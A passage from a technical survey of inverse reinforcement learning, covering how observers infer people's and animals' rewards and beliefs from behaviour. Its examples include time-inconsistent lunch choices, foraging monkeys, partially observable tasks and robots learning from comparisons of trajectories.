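The movement-cue model links features of the path, such as heading towards a truck, directly to the ratings. It matched people's judgements of beliefs about as well as the full model did, so those judgements alone give little reason to think that people reason about planning. Their judgements of desires are stronger evidence for the full model. But this evidence is less detailed than the number of animations, 73, might suggest, because desire ratings depended mostly on which of seven general types the scene belonged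 to, and hardly at all on its exact geometry.

In a second experiment in 2017, Baker and colleagues asked 176 participants to infer where three food carts were from a person's preferences and path. Participants were told which cart the person liked best, second best and least, and the two better-liked carts might be closed. The full model's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with participants' answers, compared with 0.61 for movement cues, 0.63 for a model in which the person already knew where everything was, and 0.46 for one in which walking took no effort.

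These results concern how people infer beliefs and desires. They don't establish that the inferences are correct, because the student was a shape on a screen and had no real favourite to check people's answers against.

### Giving in to a doughnut

The student in the food-truck model lacks information, but he plans well. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) also models people who don't stick to their plans. Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but take the $100 when day 30 comes. With a constant discount factor this reversal can't happen, because waiting one more day always reduces a reward's value by the same proportion.

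*Hyperbolic discounting* allows the reversal. It divides a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k sets how impatient the person is. With k = 1 and the delay in days, $110 after 31 days counts for 110/32 = 3.44 and $100 after 30 days for 100/31 = 3.23. On the thirtieth day, the comparison is between 110/2 = 55 and 100. Evans and colleagues write the value of an action at delay d as

EU(s,a,d) = U(s,a)/(1 + kd) + the expected value of EU(s',a',d+1),

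and apply the softmax rule to it. The last term depends on what the person expects to do later. A *naive* person predicts her later choice a' as if she would still see everything from today's distance, with delay d + 1. A *sophisticated* person knows that when the moment comes the delay will be zero, and predicts her choice on that basis.

In their example, Alice and Beth both prefer a vegetarian café to a chain of doughnut shops. Suppose a meal at the café is worth 25, a doughnut is worth 12, and k = 1. One doughnut shop is three steps away and another is four. The café is six steps away by a street that passes the second doughnut shop, or seven by a detour that avoids both.

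| Plan | Value at the start |
|---|---|
| Nearer doughnut shop | 12/4 = 3.00 |
| Farther doughnut shop | 12/5 = 2.40 |
| Café by the short route | 25/7 = 3.57 |
| Café by the detour | 25/8 = 3.13 |

Alice is naive, so she sets off for the café by the short route. At the door of the second doughnut shop, a doughnut is worth 12 to her and the café, two steps further on, is worth only 25/3 = 8.33, so she goes in. Beth has the same preferences and the same impatience, but she is sophisticated and foresees that she would do the same. She therefore values the short route at 2.40 and takes the detour to the café.

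An observer who assumes that Alice is well informed and consistent will have trouble explaining her walk. If she wanted a doughnut, she should have gone to the nearer shop, and if she wanted the café, she should have kept walking. The observer can only conclude that she prefers one branch of the chain to the other or made a random mistake.

After seeing several lunches, the observer is likely to infer the wrong preference. Evans and colleagues gave their model three episodes in which the same person ate doughnuts twice and took the detour to the café once. A model without time inconsistency inferred that she preferred doughnuts and treated the café choice as noise. Ignoring distances, the softmax rule would make a doughnut worth λ log 2, or 0.69λ, more than the café. The model that allowed for temptation assigned a 59% probability to her preferring the café. The difference would matter if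 she could order lunch a day ahead. Both meals would then be equally far off, and someone with Alice's or Beth's tastes would order from the café.

### One detour, several explanations

The detour also passes a noodle shop, which is closed. Beth may have gone that way to avoid doughnuts, or she may have wanted noodles, found the shop closed and settled for the café. An observer who assumes she knew about the closure will conclude that the café was her first choice. If she wanted noodles, that observer will wrongly predict where she goes when the shop reopens.

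The model of Evans and colleagues keeps both explanations. It takes a range of possible utilities, beliefs, noise levels and values of k, along with three types of person (naive, sophisticated, or not discounting at all), and calculates how well each combination fits the path. How much Beth likes noodles affects the fit only if she strongly believed that the noodle shop was open, in which case the path is most probable when she likes noodles very much.

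Evans and colleagues compared the model with human judgements in three experiments:

- They told 120 people that the person was well informed, and showed them two earlier lunches that suggested a preference for the café. These participants rated temptation as the best explanation of Alice's path, and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's.
- Another 71 people saw one of the two paths without this background and wrote their own explanations. Both the participants and the model favoured false beliefs and simple preferences over temptation, which explains the paths only if the utilities lie in a narrow range.
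- Fifty people saw the three lunches. Of these, 54% thought the person preferred the café, close to the model's 59%. But the margin of error was seven points, so people may have been evenly divided.

The first experiment is the clearest evidence that people attribute behaviour to particular weaknesses rather than random error. All three experiments use human opinion as the standard, and Evans and colleagues say the field needs a better one.

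### Any reward fits some planner

The model could infer temptation from Alice's behaviour because its designers had put temptation on the list of possible explanations. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer can infer without such a list. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, false beliefs and biases. The observer knows the person's policy π perfectly and looks for a pair (p, R) such that p(R) = π.

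Every reward function R belongs to such a pair, because if p is the planner that ignores its input and always produces π, then p(R) = π. Watching Dora and Emil under new bus routes separated their rewards because the observer knew that both were soft-optimal. Here, new environments don't help, since π can include what the person would do in all of them. For any policy that a helper chose on the person's behalf, some reward would fit the person's behaviour and make the helper's loss at least half the largest possible loss.

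Some of the pairs are absurd. Applied to Alice, they look like this:

| Planner | Reward | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Does what Alice does, whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | She wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each thing she does, 0 for anything else | She wants to do exactly what she does |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each thing she does, 0 for anything else | She hates everything she does |
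| Reverses the sign of the reward, then plans as Alice does | Alice's true reward with the sign reversed | She hates good food and pursues it by mistake |

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

A natural response is to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and show that this doesn't exclude the absurd pairs. The argument has three steps:

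1. Running the planner on the reward gives the policy. The shortest program for the policy is therefore at most slightly longer than the program for the simplest pair that fits.
2. Each of the first three pairs in the table needs only a few lines more than the policy itself.
3. Those three pairs are therefore almost as simple as the simplest pair of all.

The pair in the last row needs only two sign changes, so it is almost as simple as the true pair. Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem.

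They also conjecture that the explanation people would find sensible is much more complex than the absurd ones. It would have to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that judgements about what is irrational vary between cultures, and that nobody has found a simple rule for separating the planner from the reward.

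This conjecture is the weaker part of the case. Human behaviour is complicated, so a sensible explanation could be very long and still be the shortest way to generate that behaviour. The same construction would work in physics, where a "law" that lists every event would fit all the data. Yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics.

The reversed reward is harder to dismiss, because it doesn't depend on the conjecture. A prior that halves the probability of a program for every extra bit would favour the true pair by a factor of about 1,000 if the reversed pair were ten bits longer. But when two programs are nearly equal in length, which one is shorter depends on the programming language, and there is no agreed way to choose a language. It is easier to assume that people usually pursue what they want.

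### Assumptions that people share

People constantly infer each other's preferences, and they often agree about what someone prefers. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions* because the assumptions concern what counts as roughly rational and which desires are likely. The people who watched the food-truck animations seem to have shared the assumption that nobody walks round a building for no reason.

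A poker example shows how much the inferred reward depends on such assumptions. A player with a strong hand calls her opponent's bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confident manner that his hand is better. Both explanations fit the call, although the rewards are exact opposites. Examining how she reached the decision could show which reward she has, but only if the observer knew what the steps in her reasoning represented. Watching her play when she knew his cards would also help, but interpreting that behaviour requires further assumptions.

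Shared assumptions can still be wrong. For example, Baker and colleagues suggest that people may plan efficiently when they walk towards food, and that observers then expect the same efficiency in areas where people plan badly.

A program can imitate Alice without separating her planner from her reward, but it has to separate them to choose better lunches for her. For that, it might be enough to assume that anything people do could be a mistake, except what they say about how they want their lives to go. This assumption comes up in the discussion of *What is ambitious value learning?*, a post about AI systems that would pursue people's values better than people do. One objection there is that people can also be mistaken about how they want their lives to go.

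### Learning biases from tasks with known rewards

An observer who knows what someone wants in some tasks can use those tasks to learn how the person plans. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested this on simulated agents in 14-by-14 mazes. Some agents planned optimally. Others discounted hyperbolically, looked only a few steps ahead, or were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Each kind came in two versions, with and without random errors.

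One method trained a neural network to imitate the agent's planning in 7,000 mazes with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 others. A second method, which had no known rewards, started with a network trained to plan optimally, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the agent's behaviour. Both methods assume that the agent plans in the same way in every maze.

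The table shows the return a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred rewards, as a share of the best possible return, averaged over the six kinds of agent.

| Method | Agents without random errors | Agents with random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimal planning | 87% | 47% |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann-rational planning | 75% | 85% |
| Planning learned from known rewards | 87% | 92% |
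| Planning learned from an optimal start | 87% | 86% |
| Exact calculation that assumes near-optimal planning | 96% | 48% |

Learning did best overall, largely because it worked whether or not the agent made random errors. When agents made no random errors, learning did no better than assuming optimal planning, and an exact calculation with that assumption beat it even though five of the six agents were biased. Shah and colleagues conclude that the neural network's inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. Learning helped most clearly with hyperbolic discounters who also made random errors. For these agents, the learned planner reached about 99% with known rewards, against roughly 76% for the Boltzmann assumption.

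When Shah and colleagues fitted the planner and rewards together without the optimal start, the inferred rewards earned only 2.6% of the best possible return. Yet this version best predicted what the agents would do after the walls had moved. It correctly predicted 72% of the optimal agent's actions, compared with 64% for the version with the optimal start. This is the problem Armstrong and Mindermann described, in which accurate predictions do not show that the split between planner and reward is right.

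The agents were all simulated, so the experiment doesn't show how well an observer could learn a person's planner from tasks with known rewards. Someone who gives in to doughnuts may be very disciplined about money, so an observer who learned her planner from one kind of task could misread her choices in the other.

### Small flaws, known flaws and changing flaws

How much damage a flaw does depends on its size and on whether the observer knows about it. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers experts whose behaviour is soft-optimal for some reward close to their real one. The inferred reward then works about as well in new environments as the expert would, apart from the usual estimation error. In a simple case, the noise level is wrong, which only rescales the inferred reward. The expert's shortfall grows with the square of the mismatch,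 so a small mismatch does little harm. Alice's flaw isn't small in this sense, because no reward close to hers would make a consistent planner stop for a doughnut two steps from the café.

A flaw that the observer understands can even make a person's choices more informative. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), two rewards lie in different directions near a hole. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so her choice doesn't reveal which one she prefers. An optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger one. An observer who knows that she is optimistic can learn more from her than from the rational person.

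Flaws can also change while the observer is watching. A person who shows a robot how to do a task may overlook something at first, then attend to it when the robot asks. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) fits one reward to the demonstrations from before and after the question, but allows the person's attention to each feature of the task to differ between the two sets. Treating all the demonstrations alike would make the person's early neglect of a feature look like indifference to it. The method assumes that the robot's question changed only what the person noticed. If the question also changed what she wanted, a single reward could not describe both sets.

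## When the observer cannot see what the agent saw: foraging animals

People who watched the student look for lunch could work out from his position which trucks he could see. A biologist watching a monkey search for food knows less. She can record where the monkey goes and whether each feeding box is full, but not how clearly the monkey saw the light on a box or how likely it thought the box was to contain food. The monkey acts on its belief state, so she has to infer that state along with its rewards.

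### Treating beliefs as states

An agent that can't see the state can plan as if its belief were the state, as it did in the corridor. To write this as a Bellman equation, let b_o be its new belief after observation o. With belief b and action a, the probability of that observation is

P(o|b,a) = Σ b(s) p(s'|s,a) O(o|s',a),

where the sum runs over present and next states. The Bellman equation becomes

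Q(b,a) = Σ b(s) r(s,a) + γ Σ P(o|b,a) V(b_o).

The transition model between beliefs now includes the observation model, which is why an observer who misjudged how well the agent could hear the tiger also misread the agent's rewards.

When a soft-optimal agent could see the state, its policy left one free number in the rewards for each state. Since there are infinitely many beliefs, one might expect infinitely many free numbers here. In fact, hiding the state adds none, as long as the observer can follow the agent's beliefs. Take two reward functions that lead to the same choices at every belief the agent can reach, and let Φ(b) be the difference between their value functions. As before, the rewards must differ by

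Φ(b) − γ Σ P(o|b,a) Φ(b_o).

This difference must also be an average over states, because both rewards are. For any one action, that is possible only if Φ is itself an average, Σ b(s) φ(s), for some function φ of the state. (One such Φ solves the equation, and the solution is unique by the same argument as for the soft Bellman equation.) The new beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, average to what the agent predicted before it observed anything, so the observation model doesn't affect the difference. The difference is therefore ordinary potential shaping, φ(s) − γ Σ p(s'|s,a) φ(s'), with one free number per state. This result requires the agent's beliefs to vary enough. If the agent always thinks two states are equally likely, its choices reveal only the sum of their rewards.

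### Working back from a known policy

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments* (Choi and Kim, 2011) extends Ng and Russell's method, which assumes a perfectly optimal agent, to problems where the agent cannot fully observe the state. The observer must know the transition model, the observation model, the discount factor and the agent's starting belief.

Choi and Kim begin with an observer who also knows the policy. This can happen when engineers have written the rules of a telephone dialogue system by hand but can't say what reward those rules serve. They describe the policy as a *finite-state controller*, a set of nodes that each specify an action and which node comes next after each observation. The tiger problem needs five nodes, which track how many more times the agent has heard the tiger on one side than on the other.

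If the policy is optimal, no other plan can do better at any belief. There are infinitely many plans and beliefs, so Choi and Kim compare the policy only with slightly changed versions of it, at beliefs the agent reaches. Each comparison gives a linear inequality in the rewards. Like Ng and Russell, they then use linear programming to find the reward with the largest margin, after subtracting a penalty for non-zero rewards.

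The choice of comparisons greatly affects speed. In the tiger problem, changing a node's action and all its next nodes at once gives 375 alternatives, while changing the next node after only one observation at a time gives 39. A theorem by Kaelbling and colleagues justifies using the smaller set. In a maze with 11 possible observations, where the agent can ask a priest which of two places is heaven and which is hell, the two counts are about 4.6 × 10¹⁵ and 3,260.

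For the tiger problem, Choi and Kim shifted the learned reward so that listening gave −1, as in the true reward. The tiger's door then also had its true value of −100, but the prize was worth 5.68 instead of 10. The learned and true rewards lead to the same behaviour. With their discount factor of 0.75 and the other two rewards fixed, the agent waits for a lead of two whenever the prize is worth between about 5.7 and 31.7. The learned value is at the bottom of this range. The agent would wait for a lead of three if the prize were smaller, and for a lead of one if it were larger.

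Choi and Kim also show why comparing reward values directly can mislead. A reward that gives 3.05 for listening is closer to the true one overall than the learned reward is, but it leads to a policy worth 1.02 instead of 1.93.

A policy can pass a finite set of comparisons without being optimal, as Choi and Kim acknowledge and *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Bayesian Stopping* (2020) emphasises. But Choi and Kim's one failure had a different cause. It occurred in a simulation where a rover used a noisy sensor to decide which rocks were worth sampling. The learned reward made the expert's policy optimal, but it also made a much worse policy optimal. The policy they computed from it fell 13.4 short of the expert's return of 21.1.

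### Working back from recorded behaviour

More often the observer has only a record of actions and observations. The observer can reconstruct the agent's belief at each step by starting from the known initial belief and applying Bayes' rule. Choi and Kim then assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Their program starts with trial weights, solves the planning problem for them, compares the resulting behaviour with the agent's, and adjusts the weights.

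Choi and Kim tested this with 2,000 recorded runs per problem. For the rover, with 11 well-chosen features, all three versions of the method reached a return of at least 20. With 1,024 features, the two versions that compared how often each feature occurred, discounted over time, still reached 17.8 and 19.1, but the version that compared only total returns reached −26.4. They explain that this version did worse because very different weights can produce almost the same return.

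Solving the planning problems took 79% of the computing time on average. *Task-Guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Information* (2021) introduces a faster solver for problems orders of magnitude larger than these and lets the observer specify part of the task in advance.

### A forager with the wrong model

An animal in an experiment rarely knows the probabilities that the experimenter programmed. Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, call an agent *rational* if it acts as well as possible given its own model of the task, even if that model is wrong. Their method infers the agent's model and rewards together.

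Their task has two feeding boxes some distance apart. Food appears and disappears at random in each, and a coloured light gives an unreliable clue about whether it is there. The agent can press a button to open a box, walk, or wait. Once it has pressed the button, it knows that the box is empty, because it has either eaten the food or found none. The simulated agent had these mistaken assumptions:

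| | True value (boxes 1 and 2) | Agent's assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per step that food appears | 0.15 and 0.10 | 0.20 and 0.15 |
| Chance per step that food disappears | 0.05 and 0.04 | 0.10 and 0.08 |

The agent also slightly overestimated how informative the colours were. Its reward was 1 for food, −0.3 for pressing the button and −0.2 for each step of walking.

Here the experimenter sees the same colours as the agent, but she can't calculate the agent's beliefs exactly because they also drift a little at random. Wu and colleagues use *expectation-maximisation*, a standard method for models with hidden quantities. It alternates between calculating the probability of each possible sequence of beliefs under the current parameter estimates and using those probabilities to improve the estimates.

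After 5,000 time steps the estimates were close to the agent's real values, and the remaining errors offset each other. The fitted agent expected food to appear more often and disappear less often than the real agent did, which would make it press the button more, but it also had a larger penalty for pressing. When Wu and colleagues simulated the fitted agent, it chose each action about as often as the real one and spent about as long in each place.

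### Hope and effort

A smaller example shows how this trade-off arises. An animal has one box and no lights. Food worth 1 appears with probability g per step and then stays until the animal opens the box. If the animal opens the box every t steps, its average gain per step is

[1 − (1 − g)ᵗ − c] / t,

where c is the cost of pressing the button. If the animal believes that g is 0.2 and c is 0.3, it does best to press every five steps. It also does best to press every five steps if it believes that g is 0.15 and c is 0.2. The observer can't tell a hopeful animal that dislikes pressing from a less hopeful one that minds it less.

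Changing the rewards may not help much. If the experimenter halves the portions, the hopeful animal should press every nine steps and the other every eight, but the second animal loses almost nothing by waiting for nine. A direct bet works better. Three steps after the last press of the day, the experimenter lets the animal choose between having her open the box and getting a small portion worth 0.45. The hopeful animal thinks the box has a 49% chance of containing food and chooses it. The other puts the chance at 39% and takes the small portion. Neither option requires pressing, so the choice depends only on what the animal believes about the food.

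### Averaging over unseen sensations

Often the experimenter can't observe what the agent senses either. In a virtual-reality task used in neuroscience, a "firefly" blinks on the ground, and the animal has to steer to that spot and stop. There are no landmarks, so the animal has to use the way the ground seems to flow past to judge how far it has gone. The experimenter knows exactly where the animal is, but not how fast the animal feels it is moving.

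Two papers with the same title apply inverse rational control to this task. Both first train a neural network on a family of possible agents. The network takes as input an agent's assumptions and rewards, written θ, and the agent's current belief, and returns a good action for that agent. This avoids solving the planning problem again for every guess at θ, which Rust had to do for the bus engines. The belief consists of a best estimate and a measure of uncertainty, and the agent updates both with an extended Kalman filter, an approximate form of Bayes' rule for continuous motion.

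Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, then average over what the agent might have sensed:

1. Guess θ.
2. Draw 50 sequences of sensations that an agent with this θ might have had, given its true path and its actions, and calculate the beliefs that each sequence would have produced.
3. Change θ to raise the average, over these sequences, of Σ [log O(o|s;θ) + log π(a|b;θ)], where the sum runs over time steps.
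4. Draw new sequences with the new θ, and repeat until the estimates settle.

The sum has one term for how plausible the sensations are and another for how well the resulting beliefs explain the actions. The true laws of motion don't appear because they don't depend on what the agent assumes.

Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow (2019), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, had simplified the inference by using only the most likely sensation at each step. This can mislead the observer in the tiger problem. Suppose the tiger is on the left, and the agent listens twice and then opens the left-hand door. An observer who assumed that the agent heard the most likely sounds, both from the left, would have to conclude that it wants to find the tiger or chooses carelessly. But the agent has a 0.15² = 2.25% chance of mishearing both times, in which case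 the left-hand door would have seemed safe. Averaging over the possible sounds includes this explanation.

Averaging also lets the observer learn how accurate the agent's hearing is. An agent that always waits for a lead of two will open the tiger's door 3% of the time if its hearing is 85% accurate and 22% of the time if it is 65% accurate.

However, the firefly model uses the same parameter for how noisy the agent's senses are and how noisy the agent thinks they are. Suppose an agent hears with 65% accuracy but believes its accuracy is 85%. It will wait for a lead of two and often meet the tiger. An observer who assumes the agent knows its own accuracy will expect it to wait for a lead of five, and will infer from the shorter wait that the agent has only a weak aversion to the tiger. To distinguish overconfidence from weak aversion, the observer would need two parameters, and probably a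 task where the agent could bet on what it had heard.

### How well this works, and in whom

Both groups tested their methods on simulated agents whose parameters they knew. In Daptardar and colleagues' tests, the true value was almost always within the 95% confidence interval, and the inferred beliefs closely matched the real ones. Kwon and colleagues recovered the parameters accurately from 500 fireflies, each with 5 to 15 time steps, which is a realistic amount of data because animals in these experiments repeat the task hundreds of times. But the simulated agents belonged to the family that the program was searching, which is the most favourable case. Daptardar and colleagues warn that a good fit to a real animal would not show that the animal belongs to that family. Their method, like Reddy and colleagues' method for the lander, works only because it restricts what the agent might believe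 to a few parameters.

A follow-up, *Rational thoughts in neural codes* (2020), also looked for the inferred beliefs in neural activity. Its forager was again artificial. Pitkow describes it as a neural network trained on a foraging task, and says the researchers could find how it represented and used its beliefs.

Evidence from real animals suggests that they forage with some model of hidden food. In *Population coding of strategic variables during foraging in freely moving macaques*, monkeys moved freely between sources of food while researchers recorded from their prefrontal cortex. The monkeys decided when and where to forage based on whether food arrived as they had predicted, and their predictions took into account that waiting longer improved their chances of getting food. A compressed summary of the neural activity predicted their next choices better than the true state of the task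 did. This supports the idea that monkeys act on beliefs, but it doesn't test whether an observer can infer their rewards.

### Poor sight or a taste for light

*Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty* (Straub, Koeppl and colleagues, 2023) considers an observer who sees even less. The observer knows where the agent's body is at each moment, but not what the agent senses or believes, or what commands it sends to its muscles.

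The most revealing test takes place in a room with a light on one side. The agent has to reach a target by the last time step, and the farther it is from the light, the less accurately it can sense its own position. It first walks away from the target towards the light, then turns back. It may need the light to find out where it is, or being near the light may be rewarding in itself.

To tell these apart, Straub and colleagues track a probability distribution over the agent's belief. At each step they use it to predict the agent's next position, compare the prediction with where the agent goes, and update the distribution. In 100 simulated runs of an agent with poor senses and no liking for the light, the method recovered both facts. An older method with no model of the agent's senses found the right target but inferred that the agent liked that side of the room.

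We can distinguish the two explanations here because poor senses also have other effects, such as a wider scatter of end points around the target. A more direct test would be to show the agent its exact position on a display. An agent that needed the light only for information would then walk straight to the target, while one that liked the light would still make the detour.

Straub and colleagues also simulated four other tasks, in which they estimated the penalties for effort and for arriving too fast, and the noise in the agent's movements and senses. The table gives the median error as a share of the true value.

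| Task | Method of Straub and colleagues | Method with no model of the senses |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching with a two-jointed arm | 11% | 93% |
| Moving to a target | 31% | 199% |
| Swinging up a pendulum | 12% | 221% |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 41% | 382% |

The older method also had to use estimated muscle commands. It estimated the noise badly in the reaching task even when it was given the true commands.

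The new method approximates every belief by a single best guess with some spread around it. It would probably do badly with an agent that thinks a tiger is behind one of two doors, because the agent's average guess would be the wall between them. Straub and colleagues also expect that with many more parameters, several explanations would fit equally well.

### Tests that need no model of the senses

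All these methods need a formula for how the agent's senses work. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) describes tests that don't need one. One application is an adversary's radar, whose sensors are unknown. The observer knows the true state and the agent's action in each trial, but not what the agent observed or how accurate its observations were.

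Suppose a researcher can find out later which of the emergency doctor's patients were having heart attacks, but doesn't know what evidence the doctor looked at. A fifth of the patients were having one. The doctor treated 90% of these and 20% of the others, so 53% of the patients she treated were having a heart attack, compared with 3% of those she sent home. If she judged the risks correctly on whatever evidence she had, everyone she treated had a risk of at least c, so their average risk was at least c. Likewise, the average risk of those she sent home was at most c. The researcher can conclude that c is between 0.03 and 0.53.

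The theory also allows the agent to choose how carefully to look, at some cost that the observer doesn't know. With only one set of rewards, the observer can always find a cost that would justify the agent's level of attention. So the test needs at least two environments, with different rewards but the same cost of attention.

Suppose a reform doubles the loss from each of the doctor's two kinds of mistake. Let L₁ and L₂ be her average losses from mistakes before and after the reform, both measured in the old units. Her total loss over the two periods is L₁ + 2L₂. If she had swapped her two levels of attention, her total loss would have been L₂ + 2L₁, and her total cost of attention would have been the same. If she chose the best levels of attention, the swap can't make her better off, so L₂ is at most L₁. If L₂ is greater than L₁, she became more careless when mistakes mattered more, and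 no cost of attention could explain her behaviour.

Krishnamurthy uses a theorem from earlier work by Caplin and Dean, which states that some reward and some cost of attention explain all the data if and only if these two kinds of inequalities have a solution. The solutions give the whole set of possible rewards. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Bayesian Stopping* applies the same approach to agents that decide when to stop gathering evidence.

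However, the answer is a range, often a wide one. The theorem also assumes that there are enough trials to know the choice probabilities exactly, and that the agent starts from the correct probabilities and updates them correctly. The doctor who believed every risk was half its true value would therefore mislead this researcher too.

### When the observer does not know what the state is

Sometimes the observer doesn't even know what the agent is keeping track of, so he loses a check that would otherwise let him reject some explanations. Suppose a monkey can reach either of two boxes by noon from a tree or from a rock, each move has only one possible outcome, and the monkey cares only about where it is at nightfall. It goes to box A from the tree and to box B from the rock. If it can see everything, the places where it ends up after each box must be equally good to it, since it has passed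 up each for the other. If enough reversals like this connect all the places where it could spend the night, its choices fit only if it is indifferent among all of them.

With hidden states, the reversal is no longer a contradiction, because the monkey may have seen something from the tree that it couldn't see from the rock. It may also change its surroundings to help it remember. If it turns over a stone beside each box it has emptied, an observer who doesn't know what the stones are for may conclude that the monkey enjoys turning stones over.

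An observer who can assume any hidden state can explain any choice. Suppose that each day one of two boxes has a smell that the monkey can always detect and the observer can't. Whichever box the monkey opens, the observer can say that it likes the smell and chose the box that had it, or that it hates the smell and chose the box that didn't. These explanations assign opposite rewards to the smell, and any record of the monkey's choices is consistent with both.

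Treating the agent's entire history as its state, to avoid having to choose the states, does not help either. No history occurs twice in the same run, so the observer hardly ever sees two choices made in the same state, and a reward that depends on the whole history can fit all the choices. The observer has to assume that the past affects the agent only through some limited summary, such as its belief about a few hidden states.

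Experimenters can test such an assumption. In *Inference-Based Decisions in a Hidden State Foraging Task*, only one of two sites can give food at any time, and the active site sometimes switches after an attempt. The active site doesn't give food every time, so a failure is weak evidence of a switch, but a single success proves the site was active. Suppose the active site gives food on 80% of attempts, and the sites switch after 10% of attempts. After a success, an animal that understands the task should be 90% sure that its site is still active. After one failure this falls to 61%, and after two to 29%. These figures are the same whether the animal has just had one success or ten. An animal that adds up successes and subtracts failures will stay longer after ten successes than after one.

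Even an animal that passes this test may not explicitly represent beliefs. *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* shows that a network can act optimally in a partially observable task without explicitly calculating them. The difference could matter when the animal's goals change. Beliefs about the environment are enough for any task in it, but an animal without them might forage perfectly when hungry and still have to learn from scratch where to look for water when thirsty.

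## Choosing between parts of trajectories: a robot on a grid

Unlike a monkey, which can show what it wants only by acting, a person can also watch two short pieces of behaviour and say which is better. Engineers often train robots and other programs on such comparisons. The person making the comparison is the *judge*, and each piece is a *partial trajectory*, a sequence of states and actions that may end before the task does. The observer has to infer the judge's reward from the comparisons.

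*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) describes a judge who wants a robot on a grid to reach a treasure quickly. Path A takes one step left, away from the treasure, and path B takes two steps towards it. B looks better unless the judge believes the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right.

The robot starts in square 2 of a row of seven squares, and the treasure is in square 7. Each step gives a reward of -1, and the task ends at the treasure. Path A ends in square 1 and path B in square 4. If there is a wall at the left end, square 1 is six steps from the treasure, but if the row wraps around, square 1 is one step away. Square 4 is three steps away in both cases.

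### Three ways to score a path

The three main models all suppose that the judge gives each path a score and chooses by the softmax rule, with the score in place of utility. For a path that ends in state s_T, with sums running over its steps, the scores are

- partial return: Σ r(s,a);
- cumulative advantage: Σ [Q(s,a) − V(s)];
- bootstrapped return: Σ r(s,a) + V̂(s_T).

Partial return, which Christiano and colleagues popularised in 2017, counts only the rewards along the path. Cumulative advantage adds up how far each action falls short of the best one available, using the Q and V of an agent that always chooses perfectly. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposed it as *regret*, the same quantity with the sign reversed. Marklund and Van Roy prefer bootstrapped return, which adds to the partial return the judge's own estimate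 V̂ of the rewards that will follow the last state.

With a noise level of 1, the scores for the row of squares are these:

| Model | Judge believes in | Path A | Path B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | either | −1 | −2 | 73% |
| Cumulative advantage | a wall | −2 | 0 | 12% |
| Cumulative advantage | wrapping | 0 | −3 | 95% |
| Bootstrapped return | a wall | −7 | −5 | 12% |
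| Bootstrapped return | wrapping | −2 | −5 | 95% |

Partial return favours A whatever the judge believes, because A is shorter. The other two models depend on her beliefs, and they give the same percentages here because both paths start in the same square and she believes every step is deterministic. But the observer infers different rewards under each model. If he assumes cumulative advantage, he computes Q and V from r and the true transition model. If he assumes bootstrapped return, he estimates V̂ from the comparisons as a second unknown function, along with r.

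### When the judge is wrong about the map

Suppose the row really has a wall, but the judge thinks it wraps around. Under the bootstrapped-return model, the observer can start learning her reward from paths that end in the same square, because V̂ then cancels. For example, he could show her two routes from square 2 to square 4, one direct and one that first visits square 1. The detour takes two extra steps, so she prefers the direct route by 2 units, just as a judge who knew about the wall would. Once he knows the reward for each step, he can infer from her choice between A and B that she values square 1 at 2 units more than square 4. Her mistake affects only V̂, so the robot can ignore V̂ and plan with r and the correct map.

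When an observer saw only a person's actions, any belief about the transition model could be paired with some reward that explained those actions. Marklund and Van Roy point out that an observer can learn more from comparisons, because the person judging sees where the actions led. Clara, who overestimated how often she would miss her connection, could still compare two completed journeys by how long they took.

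This works only if the judge scores outcomes, whereas a judge who goes by regret scores decisions. If she sees the robot in square 1 push against the wall and stay where it is, she still approves, because she thinks a step to the left leads straight to the treasure. She therefore gives the step an advantage of zero. The observer knows that the step leaves the robot in place, so he can explain a zero advantage only by supposing that the step carries no penalty. A robot trained on that reward will push against the wall forever. Assuming partial return or bootstrapped return wouldn't help the observer, because he would then mistake her advantages for rewards and infer the same reward of zero.

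Marklund and Van Roy work out what the observer infers from unlimited data for each combination of how the judge chooses and what he assumes about her choices. The table shows whether the reward he infers leads to the behaviour she wants.

| How the judge chooses | Observer assumes partial return | Observer assumes cumulative advantage | Observer assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | yes | not always | yes |
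| Cumulative advantage, correct beliefs | yes | yes | yes |
| Cumulative advantage, false beliefs | no | no | no |
| Bootstrapped return | not always | not always | yes |

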